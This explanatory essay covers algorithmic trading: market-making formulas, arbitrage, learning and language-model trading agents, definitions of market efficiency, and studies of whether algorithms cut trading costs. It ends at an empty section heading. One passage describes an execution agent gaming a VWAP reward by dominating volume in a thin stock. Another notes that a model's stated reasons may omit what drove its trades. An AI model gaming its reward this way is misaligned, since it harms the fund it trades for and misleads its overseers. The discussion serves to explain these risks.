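Most market makers care how many shares they end up holding, though Glosten and Milgrom assume they don't. A firm that has bought 50,000 more shares than it has sold can lose a lot of money if the price falls, even if all its quotes were fair. *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008) gave a formula for this problem that many later models build on.

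The program begins by working out its reservation price, which is what one more share is worth to this particular firm given what it already holds:

r = s − q·γ·σ²·(T − t)

Here s is the midpoint of the market's best prices, q is the number of shares the firm holds, γ is its risk aversion, σ is volatility, and T − t is the time left until trading ends. r is below the market price when the firm holds too many shares, and above it when q is negative because the firm has sold shares it doesn't own.

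The program then places its two quotes at equal distances from r, with a total spread of

γ·σ²·(T − t) + (2/γ)·ln(1 + γ/k)

The constant k measures how quickly the program loses customers as its quote gets worse. If k is large, even a slightly worse price drives most of them away, so the program keeps the spread narrow.

Avellaneda and Stoikov tested the formula with a market price of 100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and a trading period of length 1. At the start, the spread is 0.40 + 1.29 = 1.69. With no inventory, the program buys at 99.15 and sells at 100.85. If it holds two units, the reservation price drops by 0.80 to 99.20, and the quotes become 98.35 and 100.05. These lower prices attract buyers and deter sellers, so the next customer will probably buy a unit from the program.

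In 1,000 simulations, this program made an average profit of 65.0, with a standard deviation of 6.6. A program with the same average spread that ignored its inventory made slightly more, 68.4, but with a standard deviation of 12.7. Adjusting for inventory therefore cut average profit by 5% and risk by almost half. With much stronger risk aversion (γ = 1), the program was too cautious for most firms, making an average of 31.4, compared with 44.0 for the program that ignored inventory. The tests were favourable because the simulated price followed exactly the random process that Avellaneda and Stoikov assumed when they derived the formula.

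The simulated customers also knew nothing about the future price, so there was no adverse selection. A practical program needs to widen its spread when customers seem well informed, and to shift both quotes up or down to control its inventory. It also needs a maximum holding, which *Dealing with the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011) builds into the model.

Another difficulty arises if many firms use the same formula. *Performative Market Making* (Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre, 2025) models a market where the price drifts towards the reservation price of the dominant market makers. If those firms hold too many shares and lower their quotes, the price tends to follow them down. In simulations, a program that predicted this drift to profit from it did better than the standard one. The paper assumes the strength of this effect and doesn't measure it in a real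 market, so it is unclear how much it matters. But the model does show that a formula that is right for one small firm can be wrong when every firm uses it.

### Comparing two linked prices

Arbitrage relies on a known relationship between two prices. A future on a share is a contract to trade the share on a later date at a price fixed today. A trader can get the same result as buying the future by borrowing money to buy the share now and holding it until that date, so the price fixed in the contract should be about the share's current price plus interest, minus any dividends.

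Suppose the lowest selling price for a share is $100.00, interest is 4% a year, and the company will pay no dividend in the next three months. Buying the share and holding it for three months costs $101.00, including interest. If somebody is offering to buy the three-month future at $101.12, the program can buy the share, sell the future and expect a profit of 12 cents.

Before trading it subtracts the costs. Say that fees come to 3 cents a share and that the program's own orders will probably move the two prices by 4 cents in total. That leaves 5 cents, or $500 on 10,000 shares. The whole rule is one comparison:

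Trade if (buyers' price for the future) − (sellers' price for the share, plus interest, minus dividends) > costs

The profit doesn't depend on where the share price goes next. If it falls to $90, the firm loses $10 on the share and $1 in interest but gains $11.12 on the future, which leaves 12 cents before costs. If it rises to $120, the result is the same. If the gap were only 6 cents, the program wouldn't trade, because it would lose a cent a share after costs. Small gaps can therefore persist even when every arbitrage program is working correctly.

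The firm can lose money if prices move between the two trades. If the program buys 10,000 shares and the price of the future drops by 20 cents before the program can sell it, the expected $500 profit becomes a $1,500 loss, unless the firm keeps the shares and hopes the price recovers. This risk is one reason arbitrage firms spend so much on speed.

Many arbitrage programs rely on weaker relationships that no contract enforces. For example, the shares of one oil company might usually cost about $5 more than those of another, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. When the difference reaches $6.25, which is 2.5 standard deviations above normal, a program might sell the expensive share and buy the cheap one. It gains $1.25 a share before costs if the difference returns to $5. But if the cheaper company has just lost its best oil field, the difference may stay at $6.25, and a program that looks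 only at prices will still buy that company's shares.

### When nobody writes the rules

In all these examples, a person decided what the program should do in each situation. A reviewer can see from Almgren and Chriss's formula that doubling volatility doubles κ, and so work out what the program will do if the market becomes more volatile. With a learning agent, people specify only what counts as success.

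Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the standard formula for reinforcement learning. The agent looks for the policy, a rule that links each situation to an action, with the highest average value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the next, and so on. Here γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. It is unrelated to the market maker's risk aversion. One possible reward is the return divided by volatility, so that a 1% gain earns half as much reward when the market is twice as volatile. This teaches the agent to take smaller positions in volatile markets.

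The reward can be the same objective as in a written strategy. If an execution agent lost η·v² + λσ²x² points every hour and trained in a simulated market that met all of Almgren and Chriss's assumptions, its best possible policy would be their sinh curve. Their formula already gives that curve, so training would be unnecessary. Learning becomes useful when the assumptions fail, for example because impact changes through the day or depends on orders elsewhere in the book, and nobody can solve the resulting equations. Rao's (2022) Stanford lecture slides divide the subject this way, with exact solutions for simple models of execution and market making, and reinforcement learning for realistic ones.

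A learning agent may still depend heavily on assumptions that people wrote. Kleitsikas and colleagues note that most research on learned market making still uses a mathematical model of how prices and orders behave. An agent trained in a simulator built on such a model can become very good at trading in a market that differs from the real one. If it trains on historical data instead, the recorded traders can't react to its orders, so it may underestimate the cost of large orders.

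It is also surprisingly hard to design a reward that matches what the principal wants. Suppose a fund rewards an execution agent for getting as close as possible to the VWAP. If the agent sells a thinly traded stock so aggressively that it accounts for nearly all the volume, its own average price practically becomes the VWAP, and it gets an almost perfect score however far it has driven the price down. A person writing a VWAP algorithm would never think of including this trick, so they probably wouldn't think of forbidding it either.

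Such a problem is hard to find in advance because the agent's strategy is spread across many numbers, often the thousands or millions in a neural network. A reviewer can read every number and still not know when the agent will sell. The reviewer can instead test the agent, for instance by simulating a 10% price fall and watching its orders. These tests are valuable, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

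The principal instructs a language model in ordinary words, such as "buy solid European companies when they look cheap, and avoid large losses". These instructions are easier to write than a reward but much less exact. The model has to interpret "solid", "cheap" and "large", and it may interpret them differently next week. A λ that is set too low is easier to find and correct, because it is a definite number.

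Aldridge and colleagues describe several designs for such traders. FINMEM, from 2023, gives the model a profile that includes its risk tolerance and trading style. It stores daily news, quarterly reports and annual reports in separate layers of memory, then retrieves what seems relevant before each decision. Another system has one agent examine facts, such as prices and news, and a second examine investors' opinions. A third agent combines their conclusions into a trade, and a fourth reviews the results and adjusts the weight given to each side. A reviewer can read the messages between these agents, which makes the system easier to inspect than a typical neural network. But any explanation the model writes is also generated output, and it may leave out what actually led to the decision.

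A language model can also write a strategy as ordinary code and leave the trading to that code. People can then read the rules, as with the formulas above, which makes this arrangement easier to supervise. But they can't easily judge whether there was ever a good reason for the rules. A model can produce 1,000 strategies in an afternoon, and if all of them are worthless, about 50 will still pass a test on past prices that lets through 5% of worthless strategies. Each of those 50 may come with a sensible-sounding explanation. The reviewer also needs to know how many strategies the model tried and discarded, and that number isn't in the surviving strategy's code.

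## What does "more efficient" mean for a market?

People who say that algorithms have made markets more efficient can mean three things. Trading may have become cheaper. Prices may reflect more of what there is to know about an asset, which economists call informational efficiency. Or assets and risks may end up with the people who value them most or can bear them most easily, which is allocative efficiency. Evidence that one has improved is often poor evidence that the others have.

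Economists are partly responsible for the confusion over the word "efficient". Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) defines an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information. But the paper opens with how markets allocate capital, since companies and investors can make better decisions when prices are accurate. According to *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), a survey from Australia's central bank, this link seems to be part of why the word was chosen. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* blames much of the confusion on ignorance of the technical definition, though it is understandable that readers took the word in its ordinary sense.

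### When one improves and another gets worse

In the earlier example, a share is worth either $99 or $101, and one customer in five knows which. The market maker needs a spread of 40 cents to break even. If the informed customers all leave, the market maker can buy and sell at $100 with no spread. Trading is then free, but the price stays at $100 whatever the share is worth, because no order carries any information.

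Better information can also make allocation worse. Suppose wheat will cost either $4 or $8 a bushel after the harvest, with equal odds. A farmer fears the low price and a baker fears the high one, so both would agree today on $6. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the market price goes straight to $4 or $8. The price is then accurate, but neither of them can insure against it anymore.

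Changes to real markets can also have mixed effects, and a market can improve in all three senses while some of the people in it become poorer. In 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading. A study that Aldridge reviews found that liquidity improved and prices became more efficient in the shares of small and medium-sized companies, but individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

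### Splitting up the cost of a trade

The usual measure of trading costs is the effective spread, which compares the price an investor actually got with the midpoint at that moment. Suppose the midpoint is $100.00 and an investor buys at $100.03. A little later the midpoint is $100.02. The investor's cost then splits into two parts:

| Measure | Calculation | Cents per share |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 100.02 − 100.00 | 2 |
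| Realised spread | 100.03 − 100.02 | 1 |
| Total cost of the purchase | 100.03 − 100.00 | 3 |

(Many studies double all three numbers to cover a purchase and a later sale, which makes the effective spread 6 cents.)

The market maker sold a share for $100.03 that is now worth about $100.02, so it keeps 1 cent before expenses. It lost the other 2 cents to adverse selection, perhaps because the buyer had better information. If the midpoint had risen to $100.05, the realised spread would have been minus 2 cents, and the market maker would have lost money even though the investor paid the same 3 cents.

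This split helps explain why a spread has narrowed. Say the cost of the purchase falls from 3 cents to 2, which saves the investor a cent whatever the cause. If market makers are competing harder, the realised spread falls to zero and the price impact stays at 2 cents. If fewer customers are doing research, the price impact falls to 1 cent, and trades may be adding less information to prices.

The result also depends on how long the researcher waits before taking the later midpoint. A high-frequency firm may sell its shares within seconds, so a midpoint from five minutes later would measure a profit or loss the firm never had.

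For large investors, the effective spread can leave out most of the cost of trading. Suppose a fund buys shares in a hundred pieces, each just 1 cent above the current midpoint, while its own buying pushes that midpoint steadily from $100.00 to $100.40. The effective spread is tiny, but the fund pays an average of about $100.21, or 21 cents more than the midpoint when it started. Traders call this 21 cents the implementation shortfall. It is a better measure for a pension fund, but to calculate it researchers must know which small orders belonged to the same large one, and public data rarely include that information.

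### Measuring the information in prices

Fama divided informational efficiency into three forms. According to the online economics library Econlib, weak-form efficiency means that nobody can predict returns from past returns or other market data, such as trading volume. Semi-strong efficiency means that prices reflect all public information, and strong-form efficiency means that they reflect private information too.

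The variance ratio is a test of the weak form:

VR(k) = variance of price changes over k periods ÷ (k × variance of price changes over one period)

If each minute's price change is unrelated to the changes before it, the variances add up. Say one-minute changes have a variance of 4 (in squared cents). Ten-minute changes should then have a variance of 40, which gives a ratio of 1. If the ten-minute variance is only 28, the ratio is 0.7 and price moves tend to reverse, as they do when a large order pushes the price too far. If the ten-minute variance is 52, the ratio is 1.3 and moves tend to continue, which suggests that prices are slow to reflect news.

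Researchers often treat any distance between the variance ratio and 1 as inefficiency. The ratio can detect predictable errors in prices, but it can't show whether prices contain information. If a coin toss decided whether a price moved up or down, the ratio would be 1 even though the price revealed nothing about the company.

To measure price informativeness, researchers check how well prices predict something that becomes known later, usually company earnings. Suppose two companies each earn $1 a share, but one has a share price of $30 and the other $15. Investors apparently expect the $30 company's earnings to grow faster. If companies with high prices generally go on to earn more than similar companies with low prices, prices contained information that current earnings didn't. A researcher can forecast later earnings with and without the price and see how much including it reduces the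 errors.

How informative a share price is depends on what the forecaster already knows. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, used 58,807 quarterly observations of US companies to predict how earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. Adding the current share price, the company's market value and its latest monthly return reduced the squared error of a simple model by 0.60%, but that of a richer model by only 0.14%. The richer model could already extract more from public data, so the price added less. Both gains are small, though earnings surprises are hard to predict by any method.

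Earnings tests work over months and years, so they can't show whether a price reached the right level one second sooner. That is the kind of improvement a very fast trader is most likely to bring.

### Why prices can't reveal everything

Suppose it costs $1,000 to research a company, and the share price immediately reveals whatever the researchers find. An investor can then skip the research and do just as well by looking at the price. Everyone stops paying for research, and the price no longer reveals anything. An investor who spends the $1,000 then knows more than everyone else and can profit from it, so research starts again. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that such a market has no equilibrium.

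Their solution is a market where prices reveal only part of what researchers know. The supply of shares varies at random, so other investors can't tell whether a price rose because researchers were buying or because few shares were for sale. Investors take up research until its advantage is just worth its cost. The fraction of the researchers' knowledge that the price fails to reveal is then

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

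where c is the cost of research, a is investors' risk aversion, and n is the variance that research can predict divided by the variance that it can't. If research can predict half of the variance in what the share will pay, n is 1. With ac = 0.05, the price leaves out about 11% of what the researchers know. Doubling the cost of research raises this to 22%.

The amount of random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula. More variation hides researchers' trades better, which makes research more profitable and attracts more researchers, until prices are exactly as informative as before. This cancellation probably depends on the model's assumptions, but the broader point is more robust. A program that makes research cheaper should make prices more informative, while one that detects researchers' orders and trades ahead of them reduces the reward for research.

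Grossman and Stiglitz also found that when prices reveal a lot of information, investors form nearly the same beliefs and have little reason to trade. A market with very informative prices may therefore be thin, which makes large orders hard to fill.

Fama (1991), in a sequel also called *Efficient Capital Markets*, accepted that the strict hypothesis depends on a precondition about information and trading costs. A more realistic standard is that prices should reflect information up to the point where collecting more would cost more than it is worth. This standard leaves open whose benefit counts, and Grossman and Stiglitz said they had not considered the benefits to society.

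### The value of knowing first

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that information can be worth a lot of money to one person yet have no value to society as a whole. The paper distinguishes discovery, which is finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will learn anyway.

In Hirshleifer's example, each member of a community will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims on either outcome. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5.

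One person secretly learns that the year will be good. That person's 80 bad-year claims are now worthless, but the neighbours don't know this and still buy them for 40 units of today's corn. Those 40 units buy 133 more good-year claims, so the informed person will have 333 units next year instead of 200, at the neighbours' expense. If everyone had learned the news at the same time, prices would have adjusted and everyone would have ended up with 200 units, as if nobody had known. Any corn the community spent on getting the news early would have been wasted.

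Early information becomes useful when people can act on it. In Hirshleifer's next example, everyone can invest one unit of today's corn to produce 2.5 extra units in either a good year or a bad year, but not both. At the original prices, everyone prepares for a bad year. If they all learn that a good year is coming, they switch, and each has 2.5 more units to eat. But a person who learns it secretly still prepares for the bad year, because selling claims to those 2.5 bad-year units to uninformed neighbours raises enough to buy claims to 4.2 good-year units, more than the 2.5 they could produce directly. Their investment, like everyone else's, then adds no corn because the year is good.

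The social value of early information therefore depends on whether anyone can use the extra time. A competitor might cancel a new factory if a company's share price falls three months before it reports poor sales. A fall three milliseconds before the report comes too late to change any such plan, yet the fastest trader may make just as much money from it. This is a good reason to doubt that very fast price adjustment has much social value in itself, although speed can have other benefits, such as letting market makers withdraw outdated quotes.

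### Can random bidders run an efficient market?

Allocative efficiency is hard to measure on a real exchange because nobody can see how much each asset is worth to each trader. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns those values. Suppose one buyer values an item at $10 and another at $7, while one seller's cost is $4 and another's is $8. The total gain is largest, at $6, when the $10 buyer trades with the $4 seller and the other two don't trade. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $8 seller and the $7 buyer with the $4 seller, the total gain is only $5, so the market is 83% efficient.

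Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, used this measure to find out how much intelligence a market needs. They compared business students with programs that chose prices at random. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, each market had 12 traders, and the programs picked whole numbers between 1 and 200 without learning anything or looking at the market. One version could bid any price in that range. The other could not make an offer that would lose money. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiency in five markets with different supply and demand:

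| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, losses barred | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Students | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

The random programs that couldn't make losses did slightly better than the students in two markets and clearly better in a third. They did well because a buyer who values an item at 150 can bid up to 150, while one who values it at 60 must stop at 60. Buyers with high values tend to make the best bids, and the market's rules let the best bid trade first. In the same way, sellers with low costs tend to make the lowest offers, so they also trade first.

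In 1997 Gode and Sunder changed the rules one at a time to see which mattered. Ladley reports that public bids and offers, binding contracts and priority for the best price all helped. Collecting all the orders before matching them raised efficiency further, but the market took longer to reach the right price.

These experiments are good evidence that a market can be efficient without clever traders, but weaker evidence that rules alone are enough. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat point out that the ban on losses is not really a market rule. An exchange can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but it can't stop them from bidding more than the item is worth to them, because only they know that value. Traders have to refuse bad deals themselves, and when they didn't, efficiency fell as low as 48.8%. This objection seems right, but the experiments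 still show that good rules can make a market surprisingly efficient when traders have only enough sense to avoid losses.

Random bidders also do worse on measures other than total gains. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random programs and 1.70 with people. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that even the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric. They fixed this by adding a simple learning rule, and the result was the ZIP strategy that IBM later tested against people. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that profits were also further from their equilibrium levels with random programs than with people. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) now describes some market outcomes as robust to traders' intelligence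 and others as sensitive to it.

*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and found that its results depended crucially on an unnoticed assumption about the trading protocol. The original market also cancelled all bids and offers after every trade, whereas a limit order book keeps them. Ladley cites later work in which efficiency fell when traders could use several linked markets, as most trading firms do.

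*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) cites Gode and Sunder in arguing that designing a market's rules is part of making AI agents behave well in it. That is plausible, but AI agents may look for weaknesses in the rules, which Gode and Sunder's random bidders never do. The random bidders' errors are also independent, while AI agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

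Programs that exploit other traders can make a market less efficient. In a 1990 tournament among 30 trading programs, the winner waited while others negotiated, then took the deal when the bid and the offer were close. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes follow-up experiments in which profitable strategies became more common. Once most programs used the winning strategy, overall efficiency was low, presumably because too many were waiting for others to make an offer.

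The biggest difference from a stock exchange may be that every program in the laboratory was given its own value for the item. A share is worth roughly the same to most investors because its worth depends on what the company will eventually pay out, but nobody knows how much that will be. A program that buys a share at $100 can't check whether it is making a loss, so it can't follow the ban on losing trades, the one rule that made random bidding work.

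## Have algorithms made trading cheaper?

Algorithms have probably made most trades in the shares of large companies cheaper. The evidence for small companies is weaker, and some very large orders may now cost more. The best studies use data from 2001 to 2014, when programs were still replacing people or had only recently done so.

### Cheap markets attract algorithms

Firms prefer to run trading programs where shares trade often and spreads are narrow, because the programs can then get in and out of positions cheaply. So where algorithms are active and spreads are narrow, the narrow spreads may have come first. Other market conditions also changed as algorithms became more common, including the switch to one-cent price increments and the competition between exchanges.

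Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *Algorithmic trading and market quality* (Boehmer, Fong and Wu, 2020) covers 42 stock markets from 2001 to 2011. The average quoted spread fell from 5% of the share price in 2001 to about 2.5% in 2007, rose to 6.6% during the financial crisis, and was 4% in 2011. (These averages are high because they give tiny companies the same weight as large ones.) The message traffic that algorithms generate grew fastest in the second half of the decade. Depending on the period studied, algorithms could appear to have halved the cost of trading (2001–2007) or raised it by 60% (2007–2011).

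Researchers therefore look for an event that changed the amount of algorithmic trading for reasons unrelated to trading costs.

### When the NYSE automated its quotes

The best-known study of this kind is *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011). Until 2003, clerks on the NYSE floor entered most changes to the best prices by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced autoquote, software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Trading programs could now detect an unusually wide spread almost immediately and send a better-priced order. Human traders had less to gain from the faster quotes because they couldn't react nearly as fast.

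The NYSE turned on autoquote for six heavily traded stocks on 29 January 2003, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on 27 May. Until then, researchers could compare stocks with and without autoquote on the same day. A general rise in the market would affect both groups, so it couldn't explain a difference between them. The exchange began with large, active stocks and with specialists who liked new technology, so the order wasn't random. But apart from size and trading activity, the early stocks didn't differ significantly from the others on anything the researchers could measure.

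Autoquote serves here as what economists call an instrument. It must change the amount of algorithmic trading and have no other effect on spreads. The estimate is then, roughly,

effect of algorithmic trading on spreads = change in spreads due to autoquote ÷ change in algorithmic trading due to autoquote

The researchers couldn't see which orders came from programs, so they measured the dollars traded per electronic message, where a message is an order, a cancellation or a trade report. Programs send and cancel many orders, so a lower figure suggests more algorithmic trading. For the largest stocks, it fell from about $7,000 in early 2001 to $1,100 at the end of 2005.

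In a 2008 working paper, Hendershott and colleagues studied 1,082 NYSE stocks from December 2002 to July 2003, in five groups by company size. They report that message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about 50% as autoquote came in. For the largest companies, the effective spread, measured for a purchase or a sale alone, fell by 0.17 basis points, or about 5% of its 2001–2005 average. This saved an investor 17 cents on a $10,000 purchase. The saving is tiny, but it came from a single software change in stocks that were already cheap to trade.

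The next table splits the change in the effective spread into its two parts. The figures are in basis points for each $100 fall in dollars per message, roughly the change that autoquote caused in the largest stocks.

| Company size | Price impact | Realised spread | Effective spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | −0.53 | +0.35 | −0.18 |
| Second fifth | −1.07 | +0.76 | −0.32 |
| Middle fifth | −1.39 | +1.03 | −0.35 (could be chance) |

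The study found no reliable effect in the two groups of smaller companies. Most of these stocks got autoquote on the final day, which left too few comparisons to detect an effect. Algorithms may have had no effect on small stocks in 2003, or the study may have missed it.

The fall in price impact means market makers were losing less to adverse selection. When share index futures jump, for instance, a program offering IBM shares can withdraw its offer before anyone takes it at the old price. In the largest stocks, investors got only about a third of this saving, and the rest went to market makers as a higher realised spread.

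Hendershott and colleagues had expected more competition to lower the realised spread. They argue that it rose because few firms had good quoting programs in early 2003 and rivals needed time to build their own. A related measure of market makers' revenue shows no consistent trend over 2001–2005, which suggests that the extra revenue was temporary.

Autoquote may have changed how spreads were measured as well as the spreads themselves. Suppose the published quotes are $20.00 and $20.04, and a buyer takes a new offer at $20.03 before the clerk has typed it in. The purchase seems to cost 1 cent, measured from the published midpoint of $20.02, but the true cost is 1.5 cents because the true midpoint is $20.015. Publishing the new quote at once would therefore make measured spreads wider. Since they narrowed instead, the estimate of the narrowing is probably too small.

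A more serious limitation is that fewer shares were available at the best prices. In the largest stocks, a $100 fall in dollars per message narrowed the quoted spread by about 10% but also reduced depth by about 4%. A buyer whose order is about as large as the displayed offer still benefits unless the spread on the last 4% of the order more than triples, because the other 96% trades at a 10% narrower spread. But the study didn't measure implementation shortfall, which matters more to a pension fund.

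The estimate also can't explain the whole fall in trading costs over those years. It implies that a typical swing in algorithmic trading between 2001 and 2005 would change the quoted spread by 5.8 basis points, which is more than the largest stocks' average spread of 5.3. The estimate is good evidence for the direction of the effect and for a small step in 2003, but poor evidence for the total.

### One market maker in Dutch shares

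In *High Frequency Trading and The New-Market Makers*, Menkveld (2013) studied the entry of a single high-frequency firm into a market. Chi-X, a London venue that opened in 2007, had 1–2% of trades in large Dutch stocks during its first months. Its share of trades rose above 10% in August, when the firm began trading on both Chi-X and Euronext, the established exchange. Spreads on the Dutch stocks fell by about half compared with those on large Belgian stocks, which also traded on Euronext but didn't reach Chi-X until April 2008.

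Menkveld then followed the firm for 200 trading days up to June 2008. The firm took part in 14.4% of all trades, and in about 80% of its own trades another trader accepted its quote. After fees, it earned €1.55 a trade from the spread and lost €0.68 because prices moved against its holdings. One would expect this from a market maker that loses some money to better-informed customers.

The fall of one half is much larger than anything in the autoquote study, but much harder to attribute to algorithms. The new venue had lower fees, and charges for clearing trades fell by 50–60% in its first year. The firm hardly traded on two days in late December, yet spreads stayed narrow. Menkveld takes this as a sign that other firms had followed it into the market. It could also mean that competition between the two exchanges caused much of the fall.

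### Forty-two markets

Boehmer, Fong and Wu used the introduction of colocation, which lets traders put their machines beside the exchange's computers, as an instrument for algorithmic trading. Of the 42 markets, 22 introduced it during the sample period. An increase of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading reduced effective spreads by 0.7 standard deviations, mostly by lowering price impact, as in New York. Colocation raised algorithmic trading by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so its own effect on spreads was small.

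The main test compares the same stocks before and after their exchange introduced colocation, but the exchange may well have improved its systems in other ways at the same time. Boehmer and colleagues therefore ran a second test that included the markets without colocation, and got similar results. This doesn't rule out an effect from those other improvements, but a result that holds across so many markets is unlikely to come from some peculiarity of the NYSE.

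Effective spreads fell almost twice as much in large stocks as in small ones, probably because a market maker in a rarely traded share may wait hours to sell what it has bought, so speed is less useful. The result for small stocks changed during the study. The abstract of Boehmer's talk at the Tinbergen Institute (2012) reported that algorithms made small stocks less liquid, but the published paper reports a modest improvement.

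### Charging for messages in Canada

On 1 April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging traders according to the number of messages they sent. High-frequency firms send by far the most, so they had the strongest reason to cut back. If their quoting makes trading cheaper, trading should have become more expensive as a result of the charge.

Algorithms have made trading cheaper, according to *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012). When trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%, spreads rose by 13%. Retail investors, individuals trading their own money, paid effective spreads that were 9% wider. For institutions that used orders designed to trade immediately, implementation shortfall rose by almost 29%.

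The finding for retail investors depends on the version of the study. In a draft from November 2013, Malinova and colleagues estimated that spreads rose 9% and found no change in what retail traders paid for market orders. In a 2018 version, they found that this cost rose significantly, by 0.9 basis points, or 90 cents on a $10,000 trade. In all three versions, trading became more expensive for some traders. The charge applied to every Canadian stock from the same day, so its effects are harder to separate from those of other events that spring than the effects of autoquote, which was introduced gradually.

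### Rain on the microwave links

The evidence so far favours algorithms, but Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found that trading became cheaper when the fastest firms slowed down. In 2011 and 2012, a few firms could send signals by microwave between Chicago, where share index futures trade, and the stock exchanges near New York. This was about 30% faster than fibre-optic cable. Heavy rain or snow interrupted the microwaves, so these firms had to use the cable like everyone else and lost a lead of a few thousandths of a second.

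In their 2016 draft, Shkilko and Sokolov combined records from 83 weather stations with trades in the 100 most active exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like shares). During heavy rain or snow, price impact fell by about 7%, and effective spreads fell too. Bad weather might also affect traders' moods, but the result held when the researchers used only weather in Ohio, which the microwaves cross but where few financial firms are based.

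In the winter of 2012–2013, a network operator began selling microwave price data to anyone who paid a modest subscription fee. After that, rain no longer had a detectable effect on trading costs. Spreads and price impact were also lower in the three months after the change than in the three months before, and trading volume in the 100 funds rose.

This is consistent with the autoquote study, because programs kept quoting prices during the rain while a few firms temporarily lost their speed advantage. Autoquote also mainly helped programs that supplied quotes, whereas the firms with microwave links seem to have used their speed mostly to take other people's quotes before the owners could update them. Making a market faster can therefore raise or lower trading costs, depending on who gets faster.

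Menkveld and Zoican (2014), in *Need for Speed?*, made a similar point with a model in which a faster exchange can widen spreads, because market makers trade with fast speculators more often and with ordinary investors less often. Data from a speed upgrade at Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges supported the model. The same firm can both supply and take quotes, though. Even the market maker in Dutch shares took somebody else's quote in about a fifth of its trades.

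### What large orders cost

A fund buying $20 million of shares may gain little from a narrow spread if programs detect its buying and raise their prices. Boehmer and colleagues found that, on average, more algorithmic trading reduced the cost of institutional orders, though not significantly in small stocks. They compared the price of each day's trades with that morning's opening price. If a fund takes three days to buy its shares, this method leaves out the price rise that the fund caused on earlier days, so it may miss some of the cost of the largest orders.

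Studies that follow individual orders are less favourable. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, studied about 6,000 orders from four large investors in Swedish shares. They found that high-frequency firms at first take the other side of a large order, but eventually switch to trading in the same direction as the investor if the order is among the best informed. Orders cost more when the firms traded alongside them, but well-informed orders would be expensive anyway, because the price is likely to move in the direction the investor expects.

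Canada's message charge gives a better test. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, examined about 1.2 million institutional orders from January 2012 to June 2013. After the charge began and high-frequency firms cut back, the part of trading cost that doesn't depend on order size rose by about 3 basis points. Price impact, which grows with order size, fell by about 15%. The two effects cancelled out for orders of around $2 million, where each was worth about $600. Smaller orders became more expensive and larger ones became cheaper.

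Korajczyk and Murphy also ranked institutions by how profitable their earlier trades had been. Price impact fell by about 28% for the most successful group but changed much less for the others. This suggests that fast market makers are good at recognising informed traders and charging them more. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, better detection reduces the transfer from uninformed to informed customers. That helps index funds but hurts funds that do their own research, and it may discourage such research.

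Some of the extra cost comes from ordinary inventory control. On average, high-frequency firms reduced a moderate holding by 32.4% over 15 minutes while a large order was under way, and by 21.6% at other times. If a firm had bought 10,000 shares from a fund that was still selling, it would sell about 3,240 of them in competition with the fund, compared with 2,160 if no large order were in progress. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute the difference to what the firms infer from the order, although the firms may not know who placed it.

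The favourable and unfavourable results for institutions are compatible. In Canada the average order became more expensive after the charge, in line with the findings of Malinova and colleagues, and only the largest orders became cheaper. Algorithms can therefore lower the average trading cost across all institutions while raising it for the funds with the most to trade.

### What small investors pay

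Warren Buffett has said that fast traders made big orders more expensive, but that small investors had "never had it so good". Direct evidence for the second claim is limited. Apart from evidence from the Canadian message charge, it comes mainly from Malinova, Park and Riordan's *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders*, which followed trading in Toronto from 2006 to 2012. Retail traders lost money on their market orders, but these losses were closely related to the spread and shrank over the period. For limit orders, which made up 45% of retail volume, the results were mixed.

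That is plausible, because a narrower spread helps someone who buys at once, but someone with a patient limit order earns less from waiting and must compete with faster programs. In the United States, brokers send many retail orders to wholesale dealers instead of to an exchange. These dealers usually base their prices on exchange quotes, so their customers probably benefit from narrower spreads too, but the Canadian estimates don't measure how much.

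### Bad days and later years

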